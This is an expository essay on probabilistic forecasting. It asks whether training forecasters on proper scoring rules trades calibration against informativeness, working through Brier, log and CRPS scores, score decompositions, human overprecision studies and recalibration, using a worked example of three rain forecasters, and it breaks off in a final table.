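# Whether training forecasters with proper scoring rules trades calibration against informativeness

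## Calibration, informativeness and proper scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each possible outcome. Weather services publish a chance of rain, the Bank of England publishes distributions for future inflation, and doctors estimate a patient's chance of recovery. Meteorologists and statisticians judge such forecasts on two qualities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. *Informativeness* is how well the forecasts distinguish cases that turn out differently. Human forecasters have traditionally put calibration first. Most models that learn to forecast from data are instead trained to minimize the average of a *proper scoring rule*, a single number that depends on both qualities. It is therefore not obvious whether training will reduce one quality to improve the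 other.

### A town with two kinds of day

Suppose that in a certain town half the days are cloudy and half are clear. It rains on 80% of the cloudy days and 20% of the clear ones, so it rains on half of all days. Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Forecaster B says 95% when it is cloudy and 5% when it is clear. Forecaster C says 80% when it is cloudy and 20% when it is clear.

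A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated if it rains on half of all days, but nobody can use that forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella today. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes this point about any forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain, arguing that more refined predictions would let people fit their decisions better to what they stand to gain or lose. The paper also describes a tension between calibration and informativeness, in that more informative predictions are harder to calibrate.

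B is informative but miscalibrated. It rains on 80% of the days when B forecasts 95% and on 20% of the days when B forecasts 5%, so B is overconfident by 15 percentage points in both directions. B still separates cloudy days from clear ones as well as C does. Someone who kept records could learn to read B's "95%" as 80% and B's "5%" as 20%, and would then have exactly C's forecasts. Statisticians call this *recalibration*. It replaces each stated probability with another through a fixed function, which they usually fit on data kept out of training. Recalibration does not help A, because A gives cloudy and clear days the same number, and any fixed function would also give them the same number.

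*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes an even stranger case, a forecaster who has all the relevant information but reports it with the sign reversed. In the town, this forecaster would say 20% on cloudy days and 80% on clear ones. These forecasts are terrible, but they separate cloudy days from clear ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed the reversal could recover C's forecasts from them.

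Real forecasters show milder versions of the same faults. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four services that forecast whether a solar flare above a certain strength would occur within a day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's probabilities were well calibrated but were the worst of the four at separating flare days from quiet days. Trinity College Dublin's forecast separated them better but had the worst calibration. The American NOAA forecast was best on both, so the problem itself did not force a trade-off between them.

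### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains the idea through a tournament in which each forecaster receives the score as a penalty. Forecasters who want a small penalty will report whatever has the smallest expected penalty under their own beliefs. The rule is *proper* if no report has a smaller expected penalty than the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a larger one.

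Some natural penalties fail this test, such as the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Reporting 100% gives an expected penalty of only 0.20, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Squaring the gap cures the problem. The result is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y the outcome, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Lower is better. If q is the forecaster's true probability, the expected score is

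q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the forecaster has no control over it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore the only optimum, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The misclassification rate, which is the share of forecasts that fall on the wrong side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out. On a cloudy morning every report above 50% has the same expected rate, 20%, so an honest forecast scores no better or worse than any other report above 50%. Training a model on that measure alone would not favor C's probabilities over B's.

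The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives an event 90% and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score (with natural logarithms) is 2.30. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score triples to 6.91. At 100%, the log score is infinite. In the solar-flare comparison, the Korean forecast had a better average Brier score than the Dublin one, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite average log score, because it had given zero probability to something that then occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such an error as unforgivable. Both rules are strictly proper but rank the two forecasts in opposite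 orders, so there is no neutral way to say which forecast is better.

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as temperature or wind speed, and state a whole distribution for it. The log score carries over if one takes the forecast's probability density at the observed value. The usual alternative in meteorology is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

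Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value y was at or below x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared bracket is the Brier score for the yes/no question "will it be at most x?", and the integral adds these scores over all thresholds. The CRPS therefore depends on how close the forecast was. A forecast that puts most of its probability on 19 to 21 degrees scores better if the temperature is 22 than if it is 30. If the forecaster names a single value with certainty, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.

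The sign of a score is a convention, and readers have to check which one a paper uses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if an honest forecast *maximises* the expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most newer work treats the score as a penalty, so lower is better.

### Measuring calibration

The standard plot of calibration for yes/no events is the *reliability diagram*. An analyst groups the cases by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, as C's two points do. B's two points, (5%, 20%) and (95%, 80%), lie on a line flatter than the diagonal, which usually indicates overconfidence.

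The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. A and C have an ECE of zero, and B has an ECE of 0.15. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for classifiers that choose among many classes, the common version compares only the probability of the model's top choice with how often that choice is right. This version does not measure errors in the remaining probabilities.

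ECE also depends on the bins, sometimes heavily. If all of B's forecasts go into a single bin, their average is 50%, which matches the 50% of days with rain, so B's ECE drops from 0.15 to zero. With very many small bins, chance differences between forecast and frequency make even C look miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer to let an algorithm choose the bins, requiring only that the estimated frequency never falls as the forecast rises. A small difference in ECE between two models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated unless the difference persists when the bins change. ECE also differs from the *calibration error* defined by a scoring rule, which is the part of the expected score that a forecaster loses because stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies.

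Forecasts of a quantity rarely repeat the same distribution, so analysts look at where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be at most 14 degrees, and it is exactly 14, the *probability integral transform*, or PIT value, is 0.7. Over many calibrated forecasts, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) explain in *Verification* how to read other shapes. A U shape means the distributions are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased to one side. *Interval coverage* is a coarser check of whether, for example, central 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time.

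Forecasts can produce a flat PIT histogram even when they are uninformative or faulty. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose centre varied from case to case. An ideal forecaster always knew the centre. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, which is forecaster A's policy applied to a quantity. Another forecaster chose at random among three faulty forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide. All three forecasters produced essentially flat histograms. The climatological forecaster's histogram is flat because the long-run distribution is right on average, and the random chooser's is flat because the three faults almost cancel. Pohle concludes more generally that PIT and coverage checks test some form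 of calibration but don't measure how informative the forecasts are.

### Measuring informativeness, and the names for it

Four terms come up constantly, and they measure different things.

Gneiting and colleagues define *sharpness* as how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so an analyst can compute it before any outcome is known. B is sharper than C even though B has no information that C lacks.

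*Resolution* is the variance of the observed outcome frequencies across the different forecasts. It rains 80% of the time when B or C gives the high number and 20% of the time when they give the low number. Both frequencies are 0.3 from the overall 50%, so B and C each have a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09. A's resolution is zero.

*Refinement error* is the expected score that remains after the best possible recalibration, so a lower value means more informative forecasts. With the Brier score and a fixed set of cases, refinement error falls by exactly as much as resolution rises.

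*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. For example, stretching forecasts of 80% and 20% to 95% and 5% does not change AUC.

| Forecaster | Cloudy / clear | ECE | Variance of each forecast, p(1 − p) (lower is sharper) | Resolution | AUC | Fraction correct |
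|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 95% / 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 80% |
| C | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Reversed | 20% / 80% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 20% |

Resolution and AUC differ for the reversed forecaster because resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the days regardless of direction, while AUC falls below one half when the order is backwards.

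The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces part of the confusion to 1963, when Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into "validity", now called calibration, and "sharpness", which later authors called refinement. According to Pohle, the narrower meaning of sharpness took over after 2007, though not everywhere. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, still uses "sharpness" for refinement error and "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, use "sharpness" for resolution. High "sharpness" is therefore good in the paper by Sun and colleagues and bad in Hebling Vieira's. Researchers who study neural networks also speak of the sharpness of a loss surface, which is unrelated to forecasts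 and means how steeply the training loss rises when the network's weights change slightly.

"Accuracy" also has more than one meaning. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen use it for what a scoring rule measures, which includes calibration. In machine learning it normally means the fraction of cases in which the top choice is right, and by that measure B and C are equal. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which works under the World Meteorological Organization, uses it both for general agreement between forecast and observation and for the fraction correct. The fraction correct is a crude measure. In the group's example, a year of yes/no rain forecasts is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%, but forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on the 260 dry days, or 71%.

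### Training on an average score

A forecasting model is a formula that turns information about a case into a probability or a distribution, using adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer applies the formula to many past cases, averages a proper scoring rule over them, and adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the average. With the log score, this is the classical method of maximum likelihood, and machine-learning researchers call the average *cross-entropy loss*.

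In the town, a model could have one adjustable probability for cloudy days and another for clear days. If it were trained on enough days with either the Brier or the log score, it would learn to forecast 80% on cloudy days and 20% on clear days, as forecaster C does. A model that received no information about the sky would learn to forecast 50% every day, as forecaster A does.

The *model family* is the set of forecasters that training can reach. Strict propriety guarantees that the true probabilities have the best expected score, but training can find them only if the family contains them. If it does not, the family is *misspecified*, and training can at most find the member with the best average score. That member may depend on the scoring rule because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper scoring rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

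## Why human forecasting puts calibration first

When no available forecaster is both the best calibrated and the most informative, someone has to decide which quality matters more. The best-known answer in statistics comes from Gneiting and colleagues, who proposed in 2007 that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. This means that forecast distributions should be as narrow as they can be while still agreeing with the outcomes.

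### Sharpness subject to calibration

The argument starts from an imaginary setting in which nature picks a probability distribution for each case and draws the outcome from it. A forecaster has at most the information that determines this distribution, so the best possible forecast is the distribution itself. Every user would prefer an ideal forecaster who always states it, whatever that user stands to gain or lose. In practice nobody sees nature's distribution, so the evaluation has to rest on forecasts and outcomes alone.

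Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so any forecaster can increase it at will by narrowing their distributions, as forecaster B did. Narrow distributions therefore indicate knowledge only if the forecasts are also calibrated.

Although Gneiting and colleagues put calibration first, their one closing recommendation was to measure sharpness routinely, because earlier comparisons of forecasting methods had mostly covered calibration and the accuracy of single-number forecasts.

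They also conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to ideal forecasting. They deliberately stated this loosely, and offered a weaker version in which any sufficiently calibrated forecaster's distributions are at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. Whether the conjecture holds depends on what "sufficiently calibrated" means, and a flat PIT histogram is not enough. Suppose the temperature has a true variance of 16 on unsettled days and 1 on settled days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A construction in the paper yields a forecaster whose distributions have variances of 10 and 2.5 on those days. They are too narrow on unsettled days and too wide on settled ones, but the errors cancel exactly in the histogram. The forecaster therefore looks calibrated while being sharper than the ideal forecaster, with an average variance of 6.25 against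 8.5.

A stricter definition of calibration requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow it. The forecaster in the example fails because the outcomes have a variance of 16 on the days when the forecast variance is 10. Under the stricter definition, the average variance of the forecasts equals the average variance that remains in the outcomes once the forecast is known. The ideal forecaster has at least as much information as any other, and extra information cannot raise the average remaining variance, so no forecaster who is calibrated in this sense can be sharper on average than the ideal. Gneiting and colleagues proved the weaker version only for a forecaster who issues the same distribution every time.

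Pohle's later calibration-resolution principle replaces sharpness with resolution. For yes/no forecasts that meet the stricter definition, the two measures rank forecasters identically, because average forecast variance and resolution add up to a fixed total. In the town where it rains on half of all days, that total is 0.25. Forecaster A has an average variance of 0.25 and a resolution of 0, while forecaster C has 0.16 and 0.09. Forecaster B has the same resolution as C but an average variance of only 0.05, so B's total is 0.14. Resolution is the safer measure for miscalibrated forecasters like B, because exaggeration does not raise it.

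### Why a flat PIT histogram is weak evidence

The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues also shows how much forecasters can differ in quality while all producing flat PIT histograms. The ideal forecaster knew the center of each outcome's distribution, while the climatological forecaster did not and always issued a distribution with twice the variance. A third forecaster, called unfocused in the paper, knew the center but mixed the correct distribution equally with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random.

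| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

Coverage is nearly the same for all three forecasters, but the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's. Another check, *marginal calibration*, compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster fails this check because its average forecast is too spread out. The climatological forecaster passes, so only the interval widths and the scores show how little it knows.

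The same paper has a real example, 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The crudest method took the latest observed speed and added a spread based on its own 19 most recent errors. Its PIT histogram looked flat and its 90% intervals had 89.2% coverage. A standard time-series method had a hump-shaped histogram, a sign of miscalibration, and did worse on marginal calibration, but its average CRPS was better, 1.12 against 1.20 meters per second. Choosing between these two methods would have required deciding how much priority calibration deserves. A third method, which also used data from nearby weather towers and distinguished between wind regimes, made that decision unnecessary because it had a flat histogram, the narrowest intervals and the best CRPS, 0.97.

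### People often prefer the narrow answer

The statistical principle is a norm that people do not reliably follow. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants in three studies to rank estimates of unknown quantities. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe one of the questions, about the number of United Nations members in 1987. Respondents learned that the correct number was 159 and then judged which of two estimates was better, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. About 90% chose the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the answer.

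The psychologists explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by dividing the distance from the truth to the middle of the interval by the interval's width. This gives 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 16/250 = 0.06 for the wide one. The wide estimate is far more accurate by this measure, so in their model the respondents must have preferred the narrow one for its precision. However, the middle of the narrow interval was also slightly closer to the truth, 14 away rather than 16, so someone who ignored the widths could have made the same choice.

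An example from an earlier study has the same problem. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) asked people to imagine being a senator with two aides, one of whom put federal education spending at $20 to $40 billion and the other at $18 to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. The narrow estimate missed it, but its midpoint was again closer to the truth than the wide estimate's midpoint.

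Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, removed this difference and got a different result. Two fictional geologists both expected a lava flow of 30 km, one with a range of 25 to 35 km and the other with 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of 250 participants thought the geologist with the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought that geologist used more advanced models. After learning that the lava had reached 45 km, participants rated the narrow forecast 3.2 out of 7 for correctness and the wide one 5.3. This suggests that precision is most attractive before the outcome is known. It does not refute Yaniv and Foster, because people may want something other than correctness from an estimate.

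None of these choices is strictly between a calibrated and a miscalibrated forecaster. The estimates of UN membership had no stated confidence, and one miss is little evidence about calibration anyway. In a second experiment, Teigen and colleagues gave participants a 50% interval of 4 to 7 km and a 90% interval of 2 to 9 km for the extent of a flood. When the water reached 8 km, participants again rated the narrow forecast as much less correct, although a calibrated 50% interval should miss half the time.

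Yaniv and Foster asked 43 University of Chicago students for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions. The intervals contained the true answer 43% of the time, and no student was calibrated. To reach 95%, the median student would have had to make every interval 17 times wider. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population would then run from below zero to 740 million. A separate group of students, who answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, gave intervals of about the same width, so the request for 95% confidence apparently made little difference.

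These intervals were still informative. The correlation between interval width and actual error within each student's answers averaged 0.76, so wider intervals tended to come with larger errors. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such an interval as a guide to the likely size of the error rather than as a range that almost certainly contains the truth. A listener who does this is recalibrating the intervals, which also works on B's forecasts.

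People may give narrow intervals because listeners reward informativeness at once and can only check accuracy later. Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016), in *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, report limited support for this account because earlier attempts to vary why the listener wanted the estimate had not changed how overconfident the intervals were. In their own sample of 49 people, those who more strongly disliked unresolved questions gave narrower intervals, so narrow intervals may reflect temperament as much as what listeners want.

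Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers should be. When people knew enough about a question, they could give an answer that was both informative and likely to be correct. When they knew little, they could not, and they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified. A "don't know" option gave them a way to avoid choosing between an informative answer and a safe one.

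An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern defends narrow guesses, arguing that a guess reasonably balances accuracy against informativeness. For example, "Trump" is a more useful answer than "Trump or DeSantis" to the question of who will win a nomination, even though the longer answer is more likely to be right. This seems correct about guesses, but someone who attaches "95%" to an interval is also claiming how likely it is to be right, and the usefulness of a narrow interval does not make that claim true.

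### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments give people practice and feedback, and the results are much better than on general-knowledge quizzes, which give little practice and no feedback. The largest body of evidence comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, in which participants estimated probabilities for 199 political and economic outcomes and could update them at any time. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning. For the second year, they also put the 60 best performers of the first, the "superforecasters", into elite teams.

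Training improved both calibration and resolution in both years. Teamwork improved resolution in both years and calibration in the second. Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams and also had higher resolution, and Mellers and colleagues attribute much of their advantage to resolution. Their average Brier score in the middle of a question's life was 0.19, against 0.28 for trained teams and 0.39 for untrained individuals. (This version of the score adds the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

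Calibration was good overall but poor at the extreme. Forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, partly because people failed to update them. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which covers three years of the tournament, reports average overconfidence of 3%.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiment for four years. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The training taught the difference between calibration and resolution, but also covered base rates, averaging and common biases, so it is unclear how much the lesson on calibration and resolution contributed. Trained forecasters who cited comparison classes in their explanations did better than those who cited other principles,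 but the forecasters chose when to cite them.

The tournament can't show what effect the scoring rule itself had, because everyone was trying to minimize the same Brier score. No group worked toward a different rule or toward calibration alone. Payment also didn't depend on accuracy, which earned forecasters only a place on a leaderboard. Mellers and colleagues rescored the forecasts with the log score and another strictly proper rule, and the effects of training and teamwork remained, but the forecasters had still been aiming for a low Brier score when they made those forecasts.

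The tournament does show that people working toward a proper score can improve calibration and informativeness together. They could improve both because they started with correctable errors and unused information. A forecaster who had already corrected those errors and used all the available information might still face a trade-off.

### Three readings of the priority

"Calibration first" can mean several things, which we can distinguish by comparing forecasters A and B. A has zero ECE and zero resolution, while B has an ECE of 0.15 and a resolution of 0.09.

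The *strict* reading ranks any calibrated forecaster above any miscalibrated one, so it ranks A above B. But it also ranks A above a forecaster who says 81% on cloudy days and 19% on clear ones, which is C's forecast with an error of one percentage point. Hardly anyone who needed to plan a day would prefer A to that forecaster. The strict reading is also nearly useless in practice, because almost no real forecaster is exactly calibrated and a finite record could not prove that one was.

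The *constraint* reading sets a tolerance for miscalibration and picks the most informative forecaster within it. This reading is the closest to the wording of Gneiting and colleagues. If the tolerance is an ECE of 0.05, B is disqualified and A wins. If it is 0.20, both qualify and B wins. The result depends on the chosen tolerance and on the measure of informativeness. If that measure is sharpness, a tolerance of 0.05 encourages C to say 85% and 15% instead of 80% and 20%, because this makes the forecasts sharper and keeps the ECE within the tolerance. If the measure is resolution, C gains nothing by exaggerating.

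On the *weighted* reading, both qualities count, but calibration counts more. One version multiplies the average squared gap between forecast and frequency by a weight and subtracts the resolution, so lower scores are better. A scores zero, and B scores 0.0225 times the weight, minus 0.09. B therefore does better at any weight below 4, including the equal weighting of the Brier score, and A does better at any weight above 4. A modest priority for calibration would not put A ahead.

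C ranks above A on every reading, because both are calibrated and C is more informative. C also ranks above B on the strict and weighted readings, and on the constraint reading if the tolerance is too small to admit B. A tolerance of 0.20 admits B, which has the same resolution as C and is sharper. The order of A and B depends on the reading, so the choice of reading matters most for a forecaster who cannot reach the true probabilities.

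### The objection that calibration is cheap

Forecaster A needs to know only how often it rains in the long run. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. They describe a game in which an opponent picks a sequence of rainy and dry days and the forecaster picks a method. If the method involves no chance, the opponent can work out every forecast in advance and choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, which leaves the forecaster badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who randomizes can make the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies as small as they like, whatever the sequence.

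The method relies on record-keeping and uses no meteorology. Suppose the forecaster uses only whole percentages from 0% to 100%, and records for each whether rain has so far been more or less frequent than stated. Because rain cannot be less frequent than 0% or more frequent than 100%, there must be two neighboring values where rain has been at least as frequent as stated at the lower one and at most as frequent as stated at the upper one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the past errors. Rain then tends to correct the record at the upper value and worsen it at the lower one, and dry weather does the reverse. With the right odds these effects nearly cancel, so the errors grow more slowly than the number of days.

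The mathematician Vladimir Vovk strengthened the result by showing that randomized forecasts can pass any statistical test, not just a test of overall calibration, in the sense that no betting strategy against them succeeds. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that calibration should not be used to identify experts. They recommend the Brier score, which measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

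The objection shows that calibration is not evidence of expertise, but the case for putting it first is that people need it to take a forecast at face value. Suppose rain would cost the organizer of a daily fair in the town $100, and a tent that prevents the loss rents for $90 a day. On cloudy days B says 95%, so the organizer rents the tent to avoid an apparent expected loss of $95, when the true expected loss is only $80. Over cloudy and clear days together, trusting B costs an average of $55 a day. Ignoring B and never renting the tent costs $50, and following A's forecast leads to the same result.

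This cannot happen with a calibrated forecast of a yes/no event. When the forecast is 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, so the best action for an 80% chance is also the best on average on those days. A person who trusts the forecast therefore does at least as well on average as one who ignores it, but may do no better, as with A. If the tent rents for $60, following B costs an average of $40 a day and following A still costs $50, so this organizer should prefer B even though B is miscalibrated.

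The guarantee matters most to people who don't have a forecaster's past record or the time to study it. Someone with B's record can correct B's forecasts and rent the tent only when it is worth the price. Foster and Hart give a procedure that corrects any forecaster's probabilities as outcomes arrive, adding calibration without losing the forecaster's expertise. If calibration is that easy to add, a forecaster with a long record has little excuse for lacking it, and a user with access to that record has less reason to reject an informative forecaster for being miscalibrated.

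## How one score counts both qualities

A proper scoring rule doesn't put calibration ahead of sharpness. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes the usual view that such a score is a unified training objective, rewarding both. But *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) cites a finding that training on pinball loss, the usual proper score for quantiles, can favor sharpness over calibration and leave forecasts overconfident. If a forecast gives the price that the market should exceed only one time in ten, pinball loss is 0.9 for each euro by which the actual price is higher and 0.1 for each euro by which it is lower. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) checks calibration separately because a good score might come from gains in sharpness at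 the expense of calibration.

These statements are compatible because a proper score is the sum of two parts, and a forecaster can lower the sum while raising one of them.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take all the days on which a forecaster states the same probability p, and let c be the share of those days on which it rains. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper works here too, with c in place of the true probability. The average score over those days is

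(p − c)² + c(1 − c).

Averaging over all the probabilities the forecaster states, each weighted by how often it comes up, gives

expected Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

The average of (p − c)² is the calibration error, which is zero only if every stated probability matches its observed frequency. The average of c(1 − c) is the refinement error. It depends only on how the forecaster has sorted the days into groups, because it does not contain p. The refinement error is small when nearly all or nearly none of the days in each group are rainy.

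On cloudy days forecaster B says 95% and it rains 80% of the time, so the squared gap is 0.15² = 0.0225. The gap is the same size on clear days. The refinement error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on both kinds of day, so B's expected score is 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825. Forecaster C sorts the days the same way but has no gap, so C scores 0.16. Forecaster A puts all days into one group, in which it rains half the time, so A's score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is all refinement error.

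In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the refinement error again, writing it as the score a forecaster would get by always stating the long-run frequency, minus the resolution. For B and C in the town, this is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The 0.25 depends only on the town's weather, so differences between forecasters' scores come only from calibration error and resolution.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the refinement error differently, into the part that a forecaster with the same information could have avoided and the rest. Suppose A can see the sky but ignores it. Of A's 0.25, 0.09 comes from giving the same forecast on cloudy and clear days. The other 0.16 would remain even if A made the best possible use of the sky. Only better information, such as a barometer reading, could reduce it.

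### The same split for other scoring rules

Nothing in this depends on squaring. Let s(p, q) be the expected score for stating p when the true probability is q. The *entropy* e(q) = s(q, q) is the expected score of an honest forecast, and the *divergence* d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q) is the extra penalty for stating p instead. The divergence is never negative, because that is what it means for the rule to be proper. On the days when a forecaster states p and the observed frequency is c, the average score is s(p, c) = d(p, c) + e(c). Averaging over all forecasts gives

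expected score = average of d(p, c) + average of e(c),

which is again calibration error plus refinement error.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derived this for every strictly proper rule and any finite number of possible outcomes. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had found a similar result for yes/no events in 1982. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) extended it to forecasts of arbitrary distributions, under mild conditions.

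| Rule | Calibration error is the average of | Refinement error is the average of |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (p − c)² | c(1 − c) |
| Log | c log(c/p) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − p)) | −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) |
| CRPS | ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx | ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx |

For the CRPS, F is the forecast distribution and G is the distribution that outcomes follow when the forecaster issues F. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal and the climatological forecaster are both calibrated in the strict sense that F equals G, so the whole difference between their scores, 0.56 and 0.78, is refinement error.

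With the log score, resolution equals the mutual information between forecast and outcome, as Popordanoska and colleagues note. Mutual information measures how much knowing the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. For B and C, resolution is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193.

### What recalibration would save

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give the two parts a more practical meaning. They prove that the refinement error is the lowest expected score that any recalibration of the forecasts can reach, and that the calibration error is the amount such a recalibration would save. If f is the forecaster and g is any recalibration function, then

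refinement error of f = min over g of the expected score of g(f),

calibration error of f = expected score of f − min over g of the expected score of g(f).

The proof uses the fact that g can replace each stated probability separately. On the days when the forecaster states p, it rains with frequency c. Because the rule is proper, no replacement for p scores better on average on those days than c. The best g therefore replaces every p with the corresponding c, which removes the divergence and leaves the entropy. For B, this lowers the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16.

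The theorem also suggests a way to measure calibration error without bins. An analyst fits a recalibration function and measures how much the score falls. With limited data, the analyst has to restrict which functions to consider, and if the set is too narrow, the estimate leaves out part of the error. The forecaster who says 20% on cloudy days and 80% on clear ones has a Brier score of 0.52, and swapping the two numbers would lower it to 0.16. If the analyst considers only functions that preserve the order of the forecasts, the best one replaces both numbers with 50%, which gives a score of 0.25. The analyst would then estimate a calibration error of 0.27, when the true figure is 0.36.

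Recalibration can also make forecasts worse. Berta and colleagues show that it never lowers the refinement error, and leaves it unchanged if the recalibration function is one-to-one, meaning that different forecasts stay different. A function that merges forecasts can raise the refinement error. For example, replacing both of B's numbers with 50% makes B perfectly calibrated but raises its Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.25. Gruber and Buettner describe a recalibration that leaves only two distinct forecasts for a yes/no event. The result can be calibrated and have the same fraction correct as before, but it loses every finer distinction, so they recommend one-to-one functions.

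### The rate of exchange

The two parts of the score for each forecaster in the town are as follows.

| Forecaster | Brier: calibration + refinement | Brier total | Log: calibration + refinement | Log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50% / 50%) | 0 + 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 + 0.693 | 0.693 |
| B (95% / 5%) | 0.0225 + 0.16 | 0.1825 | 0.140 + 0.500 | 0.640 |
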